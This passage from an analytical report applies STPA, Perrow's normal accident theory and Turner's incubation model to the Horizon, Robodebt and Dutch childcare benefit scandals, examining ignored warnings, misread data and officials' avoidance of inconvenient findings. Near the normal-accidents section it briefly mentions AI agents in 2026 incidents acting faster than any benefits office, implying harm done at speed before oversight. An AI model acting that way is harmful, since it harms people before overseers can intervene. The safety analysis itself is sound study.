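Feedback was missing in both directions. The tick showed that a case needed to be assessed, but not whether anyone had assessed it or what they had concluded. The officials who assessed cases presumably did not learn that colleagues elsewhere were refusing plans because of the tick. If they had known, they would have had an obvious reason to correct the mistake.

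The violated constraint is that the collection center must not treat anyone as a fraudster until a named official has established fraud and told the person. One redesign would replace the tick with a status of "not assessed", "no fraud found" or "fraud established". The software would block a refusal unless the status was "fraud established" and the file included the official's name and reasons. The person would receive those reasons and could object. The center would also report its refusals to the assessors each month. If it had refused 500 plans and the assessors had established 40 frauds, at least one of them would have wrong information.

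Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, because that rules out better ones. For example, the administration could have offered everyone a payment plan, whether or not they had committed fraud. A misread checkbox would then have done no harm at this stage. This would have been simpler than the redesign above, but some ministers would have refused to treat fraudsters so leniently.

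Neither change would have made the debt itself fair. A family repaying an all-or-nothing reclaim of €9,600 over two years would have paid €400 a month, but still far more in total than the proportional amount. The default rule that denied installments to people with larger debts who were labeled as fraudsters may also have operated separately from the checkbox. In that case, correcting what the collectors believed would have helped only some of the families.

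### One loop in Horizon and one in Robodebt

The same steps work for the other two scandals. The table applies STAMP to facts from the courts and inquiries. The analysis is original to this report and does not come from published STAMP studies, so another analyst might choose different control loops.

| | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Post Office investigators and lawyers | Department of Human Services |
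| Control action | Prosecute a postmaster over a shortfall | Raise a debt from averaged income |
| When it is unsafe | Nobody has established that money is missing | Nobody knows what the person earned each fortnight |
| False picture | A shortfall on the screen is a real loss | The yearly average is close enough when the person does not reply |
| Missing or unused feedback | Fujitsu's error log and full audit data for the branch | Employers' records, the reasons people did not reply, tribunal rulings |
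| Violated constraint | No charge until someone has ruled out a software fault | No debt without evidence of actual fortnightly earnings |
| Redesign | An independent examiner checks Fujitsu's records, and the defendant receives the findings before any charge | A mismatch starts an inquiry, and a lost tribunal case goes to a lawyer who can halt the scheme |

The Horizon redesign looks affordable. Fujitsu's engineers found the cause of one recurring fault in three days. Some faults would have taken much longer, but the Post Office could have paid for a lot of checking with the money it spent on prosecutions and later on redress.

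In Robodebt, the constraint conflicts with the scheme's purpose, which was to avoid investigating each case. If Human Services had needed evidence of fortnightly earnings for each debt, most of the expected savings would have disappeared. An honest STPA in early 2015 would have concluded that the department could meet the savings target or the constraint, but not both. That conclusion is more specific than saying the department was drifting, because it identifies a choice that ministers would have had to make openly.

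The Robodebt column also shows that "missing feedback" can understate the failure. Tribunal rulings reached the department, which neither appealed nor stopped raising debts. Leveson and Thomas allow for this by including controllers who receive correct information and misinterpret or ignore it. Sending the information to the same people again is unlikely to help, so someone else must have the authority to act on it.

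### Hindsight

Dekker notes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators almost always know more about an accident than the people caught up in it did. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists this hindsight bias as a common trap, along with the belief that every accident has one root cause. STAMP offers some protection because analysts using it examine what each controller believed at the time. Judged by the information they had, the debt collectors made an understandable mistake.

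Hindsight can still affect the diagram. Every organization lacks most of the feedback it could have, and after a disaster analysts draw the missing channel they know mattered. It is much harder to judge whether an analyst in 2012 would have singled out the "1x1" box among all the other fields on the tax administration's forms. The analyst would have had to include the collection center in the system and ask what its staff thought a tick meant. STPA encourages that question, since misread information is one of the standard causes in its fourth step, but someone must first have decided to include the center.

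Evidence that STPA finds hazards in advance comes mostly from engineering. Leveson describes a trial at a fertilizer plant that she considers the best comparison so far. Before the plant opened, an expert team used HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from intended operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, later applied STPA to the same design information. According to Leveson, the two methods found many of the same physical problems, but HAZOP had not adequately considered some causes. The trial is encouraging, but it covered only one plant, whose designers could at least agree that a fire was a bad outcome.

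### Deliberate deception

According to Leveson, STPA does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes of a loss. It identifies the scenarios that could lead to the loss so that designers can block them. Ignoring intent is useful for prevention. If the Department of Social Services had had to approve Robodebt's final calculation and draft letters, it would have discovered that the scheme still used averaging, whether Mark Withnell's assurance to the contrary was a lie or a mistake.

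STAMP is less helpful in explaining why he gave that assurance. The people he misled had a false picture of the plan, but he knew at least whether averaging remained in it, so better information on that point would not have changed what he did. An analyst could move up a level and treat his superior's demands as unsafe control actions. That would supply part of the explanation, but the diagram has no particular place for fear, ambition or exhaustion.

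People also adapt to controls. Unlike a faulty temperature sensor, a manager who wants to hide a problem may well look for a way around a second check. A design that assumes honest mistakes can therefore fail against someone who anticipates the check. The officials who misled the Ombudsman in 2017 got past an independent check of this kind.

The Horizon column of the table stops being accurate in July 2013, when the Post Office received Simon Clarke's advice about its expert witness. Anyone who read the advice had the feedback that the table lists as missing. The constraint already existed in the prosecutor's duty of disclosure. The courts learned about Horizon mainly from the Post Office and Fujitsu, so the system lacked a controller above the prosecutors with its own access to Fujitsu's records. STAMP leads fairly directly to the recommendation to add one, without deciding who lied. A designer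 can use that recommendation, but it is unlikely to satisfy a postmaster who wants to know why nobody told her lawyers.

The method is least useful when the controller at the top wants the unsafe outcome. Robodebt's cabinet committee wanted the savings, and most of the people below it had little reason to prove them unachievable. Parliament, the courts and the voters were above the cabinet, and it took a court case to make the government concede in 2019.

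### Disagreement over which losses count

When stakeholders name several losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them. This rarely causes trouble in aviation, because airlines, pilots and passengers all want to avoid a crash, but it is harder for welfare agencies.

*Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) applies STPA to two other Dutch bodies, the Unemployment Insurance Agency and the Social Insurance Bank. It combines STPA with actor analysis, which maps the interests, powers and views of the organizations involved, and uses interviews and documents for both. The losses it lists include citizens receiving benefits they should not receive, and citizens undergoing unjust or disproportionate investigations. Extra checks usually reduce the first loss but risk increasing the second.

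They found four conflicts of duty, which they call double binds. The agencies have to:

- use algorithms to work efficiently, while protecting citizens from harm by those algorithms
- consider people's circumstances, while standardizing and automating decisions
- serve citizens, while policing them for fraud
- find solutions that suit individuals, while treating everyone equally

These conflicts can change the result of an analysis even when everyone agrees on the facts. If the tax administration had carried out STPA in 2012 and ranked fraud as the worst loss, continuing to pay a high-scoring applicant during a review would have been the unsafe action, and immediate suspension would have been the safety measure. If it had ranked wrongful loss of income first, suspension would have been the unsafe action. Segeren and colleagues describe how Dutch priorities moved from efficiency and fighting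 fraud in the early 2010s to care for citizens by the early 2020s. Efficiency has recently returned as a priority, with arguments about AI and staff shortages.

A good argument for using STPA is that it makes people write down their priorities. If a list of losses leaves out wrongful accusation, a parent's lawyer or a member of parliament could point to the gap, which is easier than challenging a priority nobody has stated. But STPA can expose a political disagreement without settling it.

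Segeren and colleagues left safety constraints out of scope, reporting that the type of system and the breadth of their analysis made the constraints hard to write. This is a significant gap, because a controller is supposed to enforce those constraints. The checkbox suggests that they are easier to write for a narrow loop in which almost everyone agrees on what counts as a loss. Few people would defend treating an unassessed case as proven fraud, but far more would disagree about how many honest claimants an agency may investigate to catch one dishonest one. Segeren (2024), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, the thesis behind the article, adds that STPA "risks a negative bias" in how it treats values, presumably because it expresses each value as a loss to avoid.

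### Adapting STPA to algorithms and AI

One response to these disagreements is to involve more people in mapping the system. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, did this for a Dutch city that uses a tool called Avola to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules, so it is closer to Robodebt than to the Dutch risk model. Eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman and civil society organizations took part in the study. In mapping workshops, the municipal staff added the political bodies that oversee the system, while the civil society participants concentrated on technical details and ways to complain. The ombudsman staff added the least. One of them observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

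The analysis that followed found hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal. The city kept no error figures for Avola, and its own fundamental rights assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Complaints go to the caseworker handling the case, so there may be nobody who adds them up and looks for a pattern. The same weakness let Horizon's Dalmellington fault survive for five years, as staff corrected one branch at a time. The study is limited because no welfare claimants took part and the researchers relied on intermediaries to speak for them. It also cites Leveson and Thomas for nine types of unsafe action, but their handbook has four, which already include some of the additions, such as an action of the wrong magnitude.

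Learned models raise further difficulties. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tested STPA on three AI systems of differing complexity. A linear regression model warned clinicians that a premature baby might be developing sepsis. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, adjusted insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each one. Text-to-image models helped artists make storyboards. STPA's basic concepts and steps worked for all three, but the researchers had to adapt them for models whose workings are opaque, whose abilities are uncertain or whose outputs are complex, and they turned these adaptations into a guideline called PHASE.

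The difficulty varied with the type of model. A linear model produces one number from known inputs, as the Dutch risk model roughly did, so analysts can list the ways someone might misuse that number. An image generator can produce a vast range of images, and whether one does harm may depend on who sees it and why. Rismani and colleagues point out that STPA was developed around technologies where people broadly agreed on what was unsafe, whereas people still dispute which harms AI causes and which of them are acceptable. An analyst can write "the aircraft must not brake during takeoff" before the aircraft exists, but may not know what a new model can do until people have begun to use it.

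## Whether the three scandals were normal accidents

Leveson's methods assume that people can find and control the dangerous interactions in a system. But Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999) that some systems will have disasters however carefully people run them. If Horizon, Robodebt or the Dutch benefits system were like that, the question of who should have acted differently would be largely irrelevant.

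### Interactions and coupling

Perrow sorted systems by two properties, the first being whether their parts interact in linear or complex ways. Interactions are linear when they follow an expected sequence, so people can see what a breakdown will affect. For example, if a machine in the middle of an assembly line fails, the stations after it stop. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists features that make complex interactions likely, including feedback loops, instruments that give only indirect information, and "common-mode connections", in which one part serves several functions.

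A tightly coupled system has little slack, so people cannot delay a step, change the order or find a substitute unless the designers provided for it. A university is loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a dean's mistake before much follows from it. A normal accident requires both complexity and tight coupling. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents* gives the example of two failures that together start a fire and silence the alarm. Somebody would notice the fire anyway if the system allowed enough time.

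Combining the two properties gives a chart with four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, single-goal agencies such as the post office | Universities, multi-goal agencies such as welfare |

Perrow expected normal accidents in the top right cell of his chart. He put government agencies in the bottom row, but he had in mind American agencies of the early 1980s, so their position doesn't determine where Horizon or Robodebt belongs.

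He also called normal accidents "system accidents" to distinguish them from the far more common component-failure accidents, in which one thing breaks with predictable consequences. A dam that bursts because its wall was weak is a component failure, even if nobody can stop the water. "Normal" means that the accident is bound to happen eventually in that kind of system, though it may be very rare.

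### Three Mile Island

Perrow's model case was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Four failures combined:

1. Water leaked into the wrong part of the plant and cut off the flow that carried heat away from the reactor.
2. Backup pumps could not replace it, because someone had closed two valves for a test and not reopened them.
3. A relief valve opened to release the rising pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor lost coolant.
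4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. It showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The operators saw contradictory readings. Pressure was low in the reactor but high in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates it. They had learned not to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong.

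In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had cut back the cooling water in the same way. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, so the core was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, proposed warning every plant that used this equipment. His memo circulated for months until a manager, asked about it at the water cooler, replied that there was no problem, without making clear which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island.

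Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, thought the memo looked decisive only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and most things that go wrong in a complex plant do not matter. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001) disagreed, arguing in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain the accident. Hopkins has the stronger argument about the memo, which described a specific mistake that operators had already made. But the memo would not have helped operators who didn't know which kind of accident they were having, and they had to decide about the cooling water before they could find out.

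### Central and local control

Perrow thought that tight coupling and complexity require contradictory kinds of control. When steps follow one another quickly, someone at the center has to decide, because only the center sees the whole system and there is no time to consult. When parts interact unexpectedly, the operators closest to the equipment need the freedom to decide, because only they can work out what is happening. A nuclear plant needs both at once, and Perrow doubted that any organization could provide them. Managers usually chose central control, and he saw no solution short of redesigning the system, which would make it somewhat less efficient.

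Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere pointed to organizations that seemed to escape the dilemma, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes their high reliability theory, which holds that these organizations centralize goals and safety culture but decentralize decisions. People who share priorities and train constantly can act alone and still work toward the same goals.

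In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory and high reliability theory using accidents and near misses in the United States' nuclear weapons system, and found high reliability theory inadequate. He also added to Perrow's explanation, arguing that groups within the system protected their own interests, which made training ineffective and often prevented them from learning from accidents. Perrow welcomed this, but Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objected that adding interests and power replaced the original theory instead of extending it.

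*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the Berkeley examples actually support Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather. But the paper also argues that Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups, which make a system more complex. Designers can also simplify a system or build in slack.

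The agencies in the three scandals did not face Perrow's dilemma. In a reactor, the need for speed can justify taking decisions away from the people who know most about the problem, but nothing about a disputed shortfall or benefit had to be decided within minutes. The agencies centralized control anyway. The Post Office overruled postmasters who knew their own branches, Human Services removed the officers who used to talk to recipients, and Dutch debt collectors applied a general rule to a tick in a file.

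### Executive failure

Perrow always held that most disasters are avoidable, and he counted Challenger, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal among the avoidable ones. Later he put more stress on the people in charge. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but unexpected interactions still bring the system down.

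His view of the Fukushima nuclear disaster changed accordingly. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow (2011) associated it with the "normal" accidents that complex, tightly coupled systems cannot avoid. A year later, after the plant's operator, TEPCO, had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, he attributed the disaster to management and wrote that complexity and coupling had aided it but had not caused it. The reactors were the same in both accounts, but the evidence about what executives knew had changed. Such evidence often emerges late, so an early verdict that a disaster was "normal" should be provisional.

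Perrow made the same argument about the 2008 financial crisis. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (Palmer and Maher, 2010) attributed the crisis largely to the complexity and tight coupling of the financial system. *The meltdown was not an accident* (Perrow, 2010) replied that leading financiers had known the risks to their firms, their clients and the public, and had taken them for personal gain. Perrow argued that complexity and coupling had "only made deception easier" and spread the damage further. The argument drew on his earlier work on "executive failure".

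The 2012 definition is hard to apply strictly, because even Three Mile Island does not meet it. The plant had three backup pumps out of service in breach of federal rules, and Perrow wrote that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. But he argued that trying harder would only have delayed one. A more usable test is therefore whether a careful organization running the same system would eventually have had the same kind of disaster.

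### The criteria applied

The table applies Perrow's criteria to the three scandals, with Three Mile Island for comparison. Horizon has two rows because the criteria give different results for the software faults and the prosecutions.

| | Several failures? | Unexpected interaction? | Could operators understand it at the time? | Time to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes, four | Mostly, despite a similar event in Ohio | Not for about two hours | Very little |
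| Robodebt | No, one unlawful method | No, officials had described the problem before the launch | Yes | Yes, over four years |
| Horizon's software faults | Often | Often | Fujitsu's engineers could, postmasters rarely | Usually, because staff could correct the accounts |
| Horizon prosecutions | Yes, in the software, the investigations and disclosure | No | Yes, with Fujitsu's records | Yes, before every charge |
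| Dutch affair | Yes, across several bodies | Partly | Each part, but perhaps not the whole | Yes, years |

Robodebt is the easiest of the three to judge. In Perrow's terms it was a component failure, caused by a faulty rule. Income averaging, the lack of investigation and the burden on recipients were meant to work together, because the savings depended on raising debts against people who did not reply. The department's pause in 2017 also shows that the scheme was loosely coupled.

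Robodebt is a closer match for the "calculated risk" accident in Perrow's 1981 article, in which people know of a danger and decide to accept it. Perrow found the category messy because owners avoid admitting that they made any calculation. Human Services did make one before the launch, when it estimated how much averaging inflated debts. Robodebt would count as a normal accident only if its method had been lawful and reasonably accurate, and had gone wrong only through a combination of events that nobody could have predicted, such as an unannounced change in how the tax office recorded income.

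Some of Horizon's faults look like small versions of Perrow's accidents. At Dalmellington, the scripts for logging on and off interfered with each other, and the delivery screen wrongly prompted the postmaster to enter the same transfer again, much as the light at Three Mile Island misled the operators about the valve. But according to the podcast Talking About Organizations, Perrow reserved the word "accident" for damage that puts a system out of use and called lesser events incidents. Horizon kept running, and staff corrected most of the duplicate transfers.

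The faults also recurred. Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that a particular normal accident is unlikely to happen twice because it depends on a rare coincidence, but the Dalmellington fault kept appearing for five years. He contrasts normal accidents with epistemic accidents, in which engineers rely on a reasonable belief that turns out to be false, and which tend to recur. In 1988, for example, a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because tiny cracks had joined up in a way that engineers had not thought possible between inspections. Some people's faith in Horizon may have started as a reasonable mistake of this kind, but it was no longer reasonable for anyone who could read the error log.

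The Post Office prosecutions would count as normal accidents only if nobody could have detected the software faults before trial, even by looking. That may be true of a few shortfalls that no one has ever traced, but the Post Office often did not look. Perrow's argument about the number of warnings is a fair defense of a busy help desk, since most entries in Fujitsu's log had nothing to do with any given branch. It applies poorly to a prosecutor, who had one branch and a limited period to check and could delay the charge until someone had done so. A careful prosecutor using the same faulty software would have dropped cases or never brought them.

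### The Dutch affair as the closest candidate

The Dutch affair had more of the features that Perrow associated with complexity. The "1x1" tick was a common-mode connection, because one office used it as a reminder to assess a file and another treated it as proof of fraud. The affair also had feedback loops, since the money withheld to settle one mother's old reclaims may have caused the shortfall that led to a new one. Officials who each understood their own step could easily have missed this.

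Perrow accepted that a group of organizations can have a system accident. He cited Lee Clarke's study of a government building in Binghamton, New York, that was contaminated with dioxins. The contamination was a simple component failure, but the public and private bodies that responded fought over the cause, the risk and the cleanup until their response failed as well. The Dutch ministries, tax administration, debt collectors and courts could also be seen as a group that had a system accident.

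Whether the scandals were tightly coupled depends on whether we consider the state or the families. The state had years to stop, but a family without savings had almost no slack. For the mother in the Hague case, reclaims of one benefit spread to her other benefits and then to her wages. This case supports Hopkins's complaint that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined, because the same events were loosely coupled for the ministry and tightly coupled for the household.

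On balance, the affair still does not count as a normal accident. The all-or-nothing rule caused most of the financial damage, and simple arithmetic was enough to foresee its effect on a parent with a small shortfall. Finance ministry officials were discussing a softer rule by 2012. The affair would have been a normal accident only if families had been ruined under a proportionate rule by misunderstandings between departments that nobody could have caught in time. The tick may have harmed some people in a similar way, and their cases would then be a small normal accident within a mostly avoidable scandal.

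Perrow's advice on design is still useful. The state could loosen the coupling by limiting the total its agencies may collect from one household at a time, which would protect families from mistakes nobody has foreseen. Automation could easily tighten the coupling. If agencies shared suspicions instantly and software then stopped payments and collected debts within the hour, families would be harmed before any official saw the file. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI components to make normal accidents more likely because operators will understand less of what is happening. The AI agents in the 2026 incidents also acted far faster than any benefits office.

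### Whether "normal" excuses anyone

Perrow did not intend "normal" as an excuse. In 1981 he wrote that no owner of a high-risk system wants a category of normal accidents, because using it would mean admitting liability for building something that was bound to fail. Owners would rather blame the operators, or call the accident "discrete", meaning that one part broke and they have fixed it. Horizon's operators were the postmasters, and an investigator following Perrow would have examined the system before accusing them.

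The label "normal accident" is more convenient for managers, who neither designed the system nor operated it. Downer accepts that people could use the idea of blameless accidents to deny responsibility, and he has no simple rule for telling when they are right. Judging this is easier in these scandals, because many of the warnings were specific and in writing. Someone who received an accurate warning, understood it, and had the time and authority to act cannot blame the system's complexity. Anyone at the Post Office who read Simon Clarke's advice about the expert witness, had the power to act, and kept quiet therefore cannot use that excuse, but a Dutch debt collector whose own organization had told him that a tick meant fraud fairly can.

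## How warnings accumulated for years: incubation and latent conditions

People wrote accurate warnings about Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit, but for years little came of them. Barry Turner's theory of disasters deals with how this happens. He set it out in a 1976 article and expanded it in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), using 11 years of British inquiry reports.

### Turner's six stages

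Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three disasters. One was at Aberfan in South Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountainside onto a village school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. McLean (2009), in *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*, recalls that low cloud hid the slide, so villagers heard it but didn't see it.

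UNESP's *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian teaching slides on a later edition of Turner's book, gives his six stages. The Aberfan examples show how they work:

1. **A notionally normal start.** People share beliefs about a hazard, and their laws and customs seem adequate. In South Wales almost everyone believed that mining was dangerous but that tips were not.
2. **Incubation.** Events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people miss or misread them. Tips had slid before, including at Aberfan.
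3. **A precipitating event.** Something commands attention and changes how people see the earlier events.
4. **Onset.** The precautions collapse and the immediate harm follows.
5. **Rescue and salvage.**
6. **Full cultural readjustment.** People investigate, then change their beliefs and precautions. Parliament passed a law on the safety of tips in 1969.

One recurring feature Turner found in the incubation period was that organizations dismissed complaints from outsiders. In 1963 an engineer at the local council wrote to the National Coal Board about the danger its tip posed to the school below.

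A danger can also persist because of a decoy, a real problem that people fix, believing they have removed the danger. Complaints at Aberfan focused on tailings, a fine, wet waste. When the National Coal Board stopped tipping tailings there, residents thought they had won, but the danger remained because the heap still stood on a spring.

Information was also scattered among the Board, the council, the mines inspectors, the miners' union and the local member of parliament. All of them had dealings with the mine, but nobody regularly checked whether its tips were stable. Tombs (1990) quotes Turner's general point that the people with the power to act do not get the relevant information in time and in a form they can use.

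People can miss a warning, fail to see it as a sign of danger, or underestimate the risk. UNESP's slides include these errors in the incubation period, but not failures to act on warnings that people understood.

### Latent conditions and layers of defense

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, which is among the Post Office inquiry's documents, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, such as a pilot's slip, from latent failures. Latent failures are hidden weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators create long before anything goes wrong. He attributed only about 8% of 387 root causes of incidents at nuclear plants to operators. A well-defended system has several layers of protection, and an accident happens only when weaknesses in all of them line up. He later compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with the weaknesses as the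 holes.

One pressure can open all the holes, although the picture suggests that they open independently. If three checks each miss a bad scheme one time in ten and the misses are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Now suppose that in 5% of cases pressure from the top makes each check miss nine times in ten, and that in the other cases each misses about 6% of the time. All three now fail together about one time in 27, but testing the checks separately would not reveal the change, because each still misses one bad scheme in ten overall.

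Dekker also thought Turner's and Reason's theories were too mechanical. According to Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*, Dekker called the two men "Newtonian" because they still looked for the broken component.

The objection is fair to the Swiss cheese model but less so to Reason's 1990 paper, which argued that one bad decision can produce many different weaknesses further down the organization, and that senior people have the most opportunity to create them. The objection does change the remedy. Another layer adds little protection if the same pressure reaches it, so at least one check has to be beyond that pressure.

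In Robodebt, the promised savings and the wish to please ministers weakened several checks at once, including the lawyers, the second department and the cabinet paperwork. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) quotes Terry Carney, the law professor who had sat on the tribunal, describing a "complete breakdown of all the accountability checks and balances". His own rulings against averaged debts are an exception. The tribunal was not exposed to the same pressure, but it could only decide individual cases.

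### Who had which warning

The Post Office had an independent expert's view of Horizon within a few years of the rollout. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office's former chief operating officer, David Miller, admitted approving a £180,000 payment to a postmaster in Lancashire to keep the problems the expert had found from becoming public.

| Horizon | Warning | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| By 1999 | Horizon can show false losses | Some Fujitsu staff |
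| About 2004 | An expert finds faults at a Lancashire branch | The Post Office, which settles the case |
| 2009 | Seven postmasters describe false shortfalls | Readers of a trade magazine |
| 2010 | A fault affects about 60 branch accounts | Fujitsu and Post Office staff |
| 2013 | An expert witness kept known bugs from the courts | The Post Office and its lawyers |
| 2019 | The High Court finds Horizon unreliable | Everyone |

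In Australia, Robodebt's victims complained almost as soon as the scheme became fully automatic. Eltham's *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster* dates their first reports of threatening calls from debt collectors to late 2016. InnovationAus' *The dangerous culture that created Robodebt and RoboNDIS* quotes an official finding that in 2017 Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, failed to investigate legal criticism made at a public meeting of administrative lawyers, or to inform her minister fully about it.

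| Robodebt | Warning | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Averaging conflicts with the law | Social Services, then Human Services |
| Late 2016 | People receive demands for debts they do not owe | Recipients, front-line staff, journalists |
| 2017 | Consultants find the scheme unfit for purpose | Human Services |
| 2017 | A tribunal sets aside averaged debts | Human Services and the people who appealed |
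| 2017 | Lawyers criticize the scheme in public | The head of Human Services |
| 2019 | The Solicitor-General finds parts of it unlawful | The government, then everyone |

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax administration, advised that it had wronged the parents in the 2014 agency investigation and should compensate them. Her memo became public only in 2020.

| Dutch affair | Warning | Who had it |
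|---|---|---|
| 2012 | All-or-nothing reclaims may be too harsh | Finance ministry officials |
| 2014 | Parents lose benefits and do not know what proof to send | 235 families, their lawyers, the tax administration |
| March 2017 | The administration should compensate them | Managers in the benefits service |
| August 2017 | The parents' treatment was disproportionate | The National Ombudsman, in a public report |
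| 2018 | Families describe the effects | Newspaper readers, television viewers, parliament |
| 2019 | The Council of State abandons the strict reading | Everyone |

Most of Turner's features appear in all three cases. Outsiders' complaints had no effect, and Human Services rejected meetings proposed by the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body representing welfare charities.

The scandals also had decoys, problems that drew attention away from more serious ones. When Human Services paused Robodebt in January 2017, it worked on the letters and the website, which did need work, but left averaging in place. In the Netherlands, the decoy was organized fraud. After reports in 2013 that gangs had brought Bulgarians into the country to claim benefits, politicians demanded stricter checks. The fraud was real, but it had little to do with cases like that of a parent who was €400 short.

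Scattered information is the part of Turner's account that fits these scandals least well. At Aberfan, nobody had combined the available information. But by 2013 the Post Office had enough information in its own offices to stop relying on its expert witness, and by early 2015 Human Services knew of Social Services' legal objection. The Dutch case is closer to Turner's account, because the people who misread the "1x1" tick lacked information that another office had. Even there, the managers responsible received a clear recommendation in Palmen's memo.

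### Why the warnings did not travel

Robert van Krieken's *The Organization of Ignorance* (2024) offers an explanation for why warnings had no effect. Sociologists of organizations have argued that people in organizations can produce ignorance and find it useful. Van Krieken applies this idea to Robodebt, where he sees systemic, wilful ignorance in the dealings between law, bureaucracy and politics.

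Hannah and Botterill, in *Ignoring harm, saving face*, use the evidence given to the Royal Commission to analyze how officials did this. RealKM Magazine's *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025), a summary that wrongly calls Robodebt an AI system, lists four strategies that they identified:

- Officials avoided consulting people who might object.
- They learned what not to ask. Social Services staff who had opposed the plan showed little curiosity about what Human Services then built.
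- They kept inconvenient knowledge out of writing. The consultancy PwC concluded that the scheme needed substantial redesign and told Human Services so. The department paid in full but did not want the final report, which the consultants began to call the "non-report".
- They told a misleading story, that the way of assessing income had not changed, and argued about details of the online system.

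The PwC episode is hard to describe as a misread warning, because a department that pays for a report and declines to receive it has some idea of what the report contains. No one needs to have lied, since each official could truthfully say that no written finding existed. Avoiding a written finding falls between the honest misreading Turner described and plain deceit. This also fits Horizon, where Rod Ismay objected to an independent review in 2010 because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court.

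Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* attributes the ignorance partly to the division of responsibility between the two departments. This seems right for Social Services, which could treat the scheme as someone else's responsibility after February 2015. It explains less about Human Services, which ran the scheme and received most of the warnings.

Van Krieken attributes Robodebt partly to a "will to ignorance", a phrase from Nietzsche, which he regards as normal in organizations. But if every organization has one, it can't explain why this scheme did so much damage when others did not. The difference was probably that recipients had no easy way to put their evidence in front of someone the department had to obey.

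### Harm before the trigger

Turner defined a disaster as an event concentrated in time and space. At Aberfan, people died within minutes after years of warnings. In the three scandals, however, people lost money, homes and, in Britain, their liberty throughout the incubation period. *Beyond metrics?* also stretches the theory in this way, applying it to English hospital scandals such as Stafford, where patients suffered poor care for years.

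The difference affects how far an organization can claim it misunderstood the warnings. A council engineer who fears that a coal tip will slide may be wrong, and nobody can check until it moves. A payslip showing that someone earned nothing in March is evidence that the harm has already happened. Clarke writes that Robodebt continued for three years after ample evidence had accumulated against it. The agencies could easily discount such evidence because they had already classed the people who supplied it as thieves, cheats or debtors. Officials also ignored the residents of Aberfan, but had not accused them of anything.

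Slow harm also doesn't force anyone to stop. In UNESP's account of Turner, the physical properties of the precipitating event compel people to reconsider. The scandals had no such event, so someone had to persuade each audience separately.

Robodebt comes closest to having a single trigger. Whiteford describes complaints, several inquiries and then a Federal Court case. Press coverage in early 2017 had led only to a pause. The court case did more because the government would have had to defend averaging before a judge, just after its own senior lawyer had advised against the scheme. Whiteford also thinks the outcome was foreseeable from the start, whereas Turner would say that only a few dissenters could have foreseen it.

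The Dutch scandal had what Turner called a progressive trigger, meaning a series of linked events. Newspaper and television reports from 2018 prompted questions in parliament, the Council of State changed its position in 2019, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021 after the parliamentary committee's report.

The Horizon scandal had two triggers. The 2019 judgment persuaded the courts, which then began to overturn convictions, and the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, broadcast in January 2024, persuaded the public. The drama revealed little that a reader of the judgments did not already know, but by the end of May Parliament had passed a law quashing convictions in bulk. This closely fits Turner's idea that a trigger changes the meaning of old information. However, his theory gives no reason to expect a trigger at all. Without Alan Bates and other campaigners, lawyers willing to take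 the case and a good scriptwriter, the Post Office might still be defending most of those convictions.

### Whether readjustment followed

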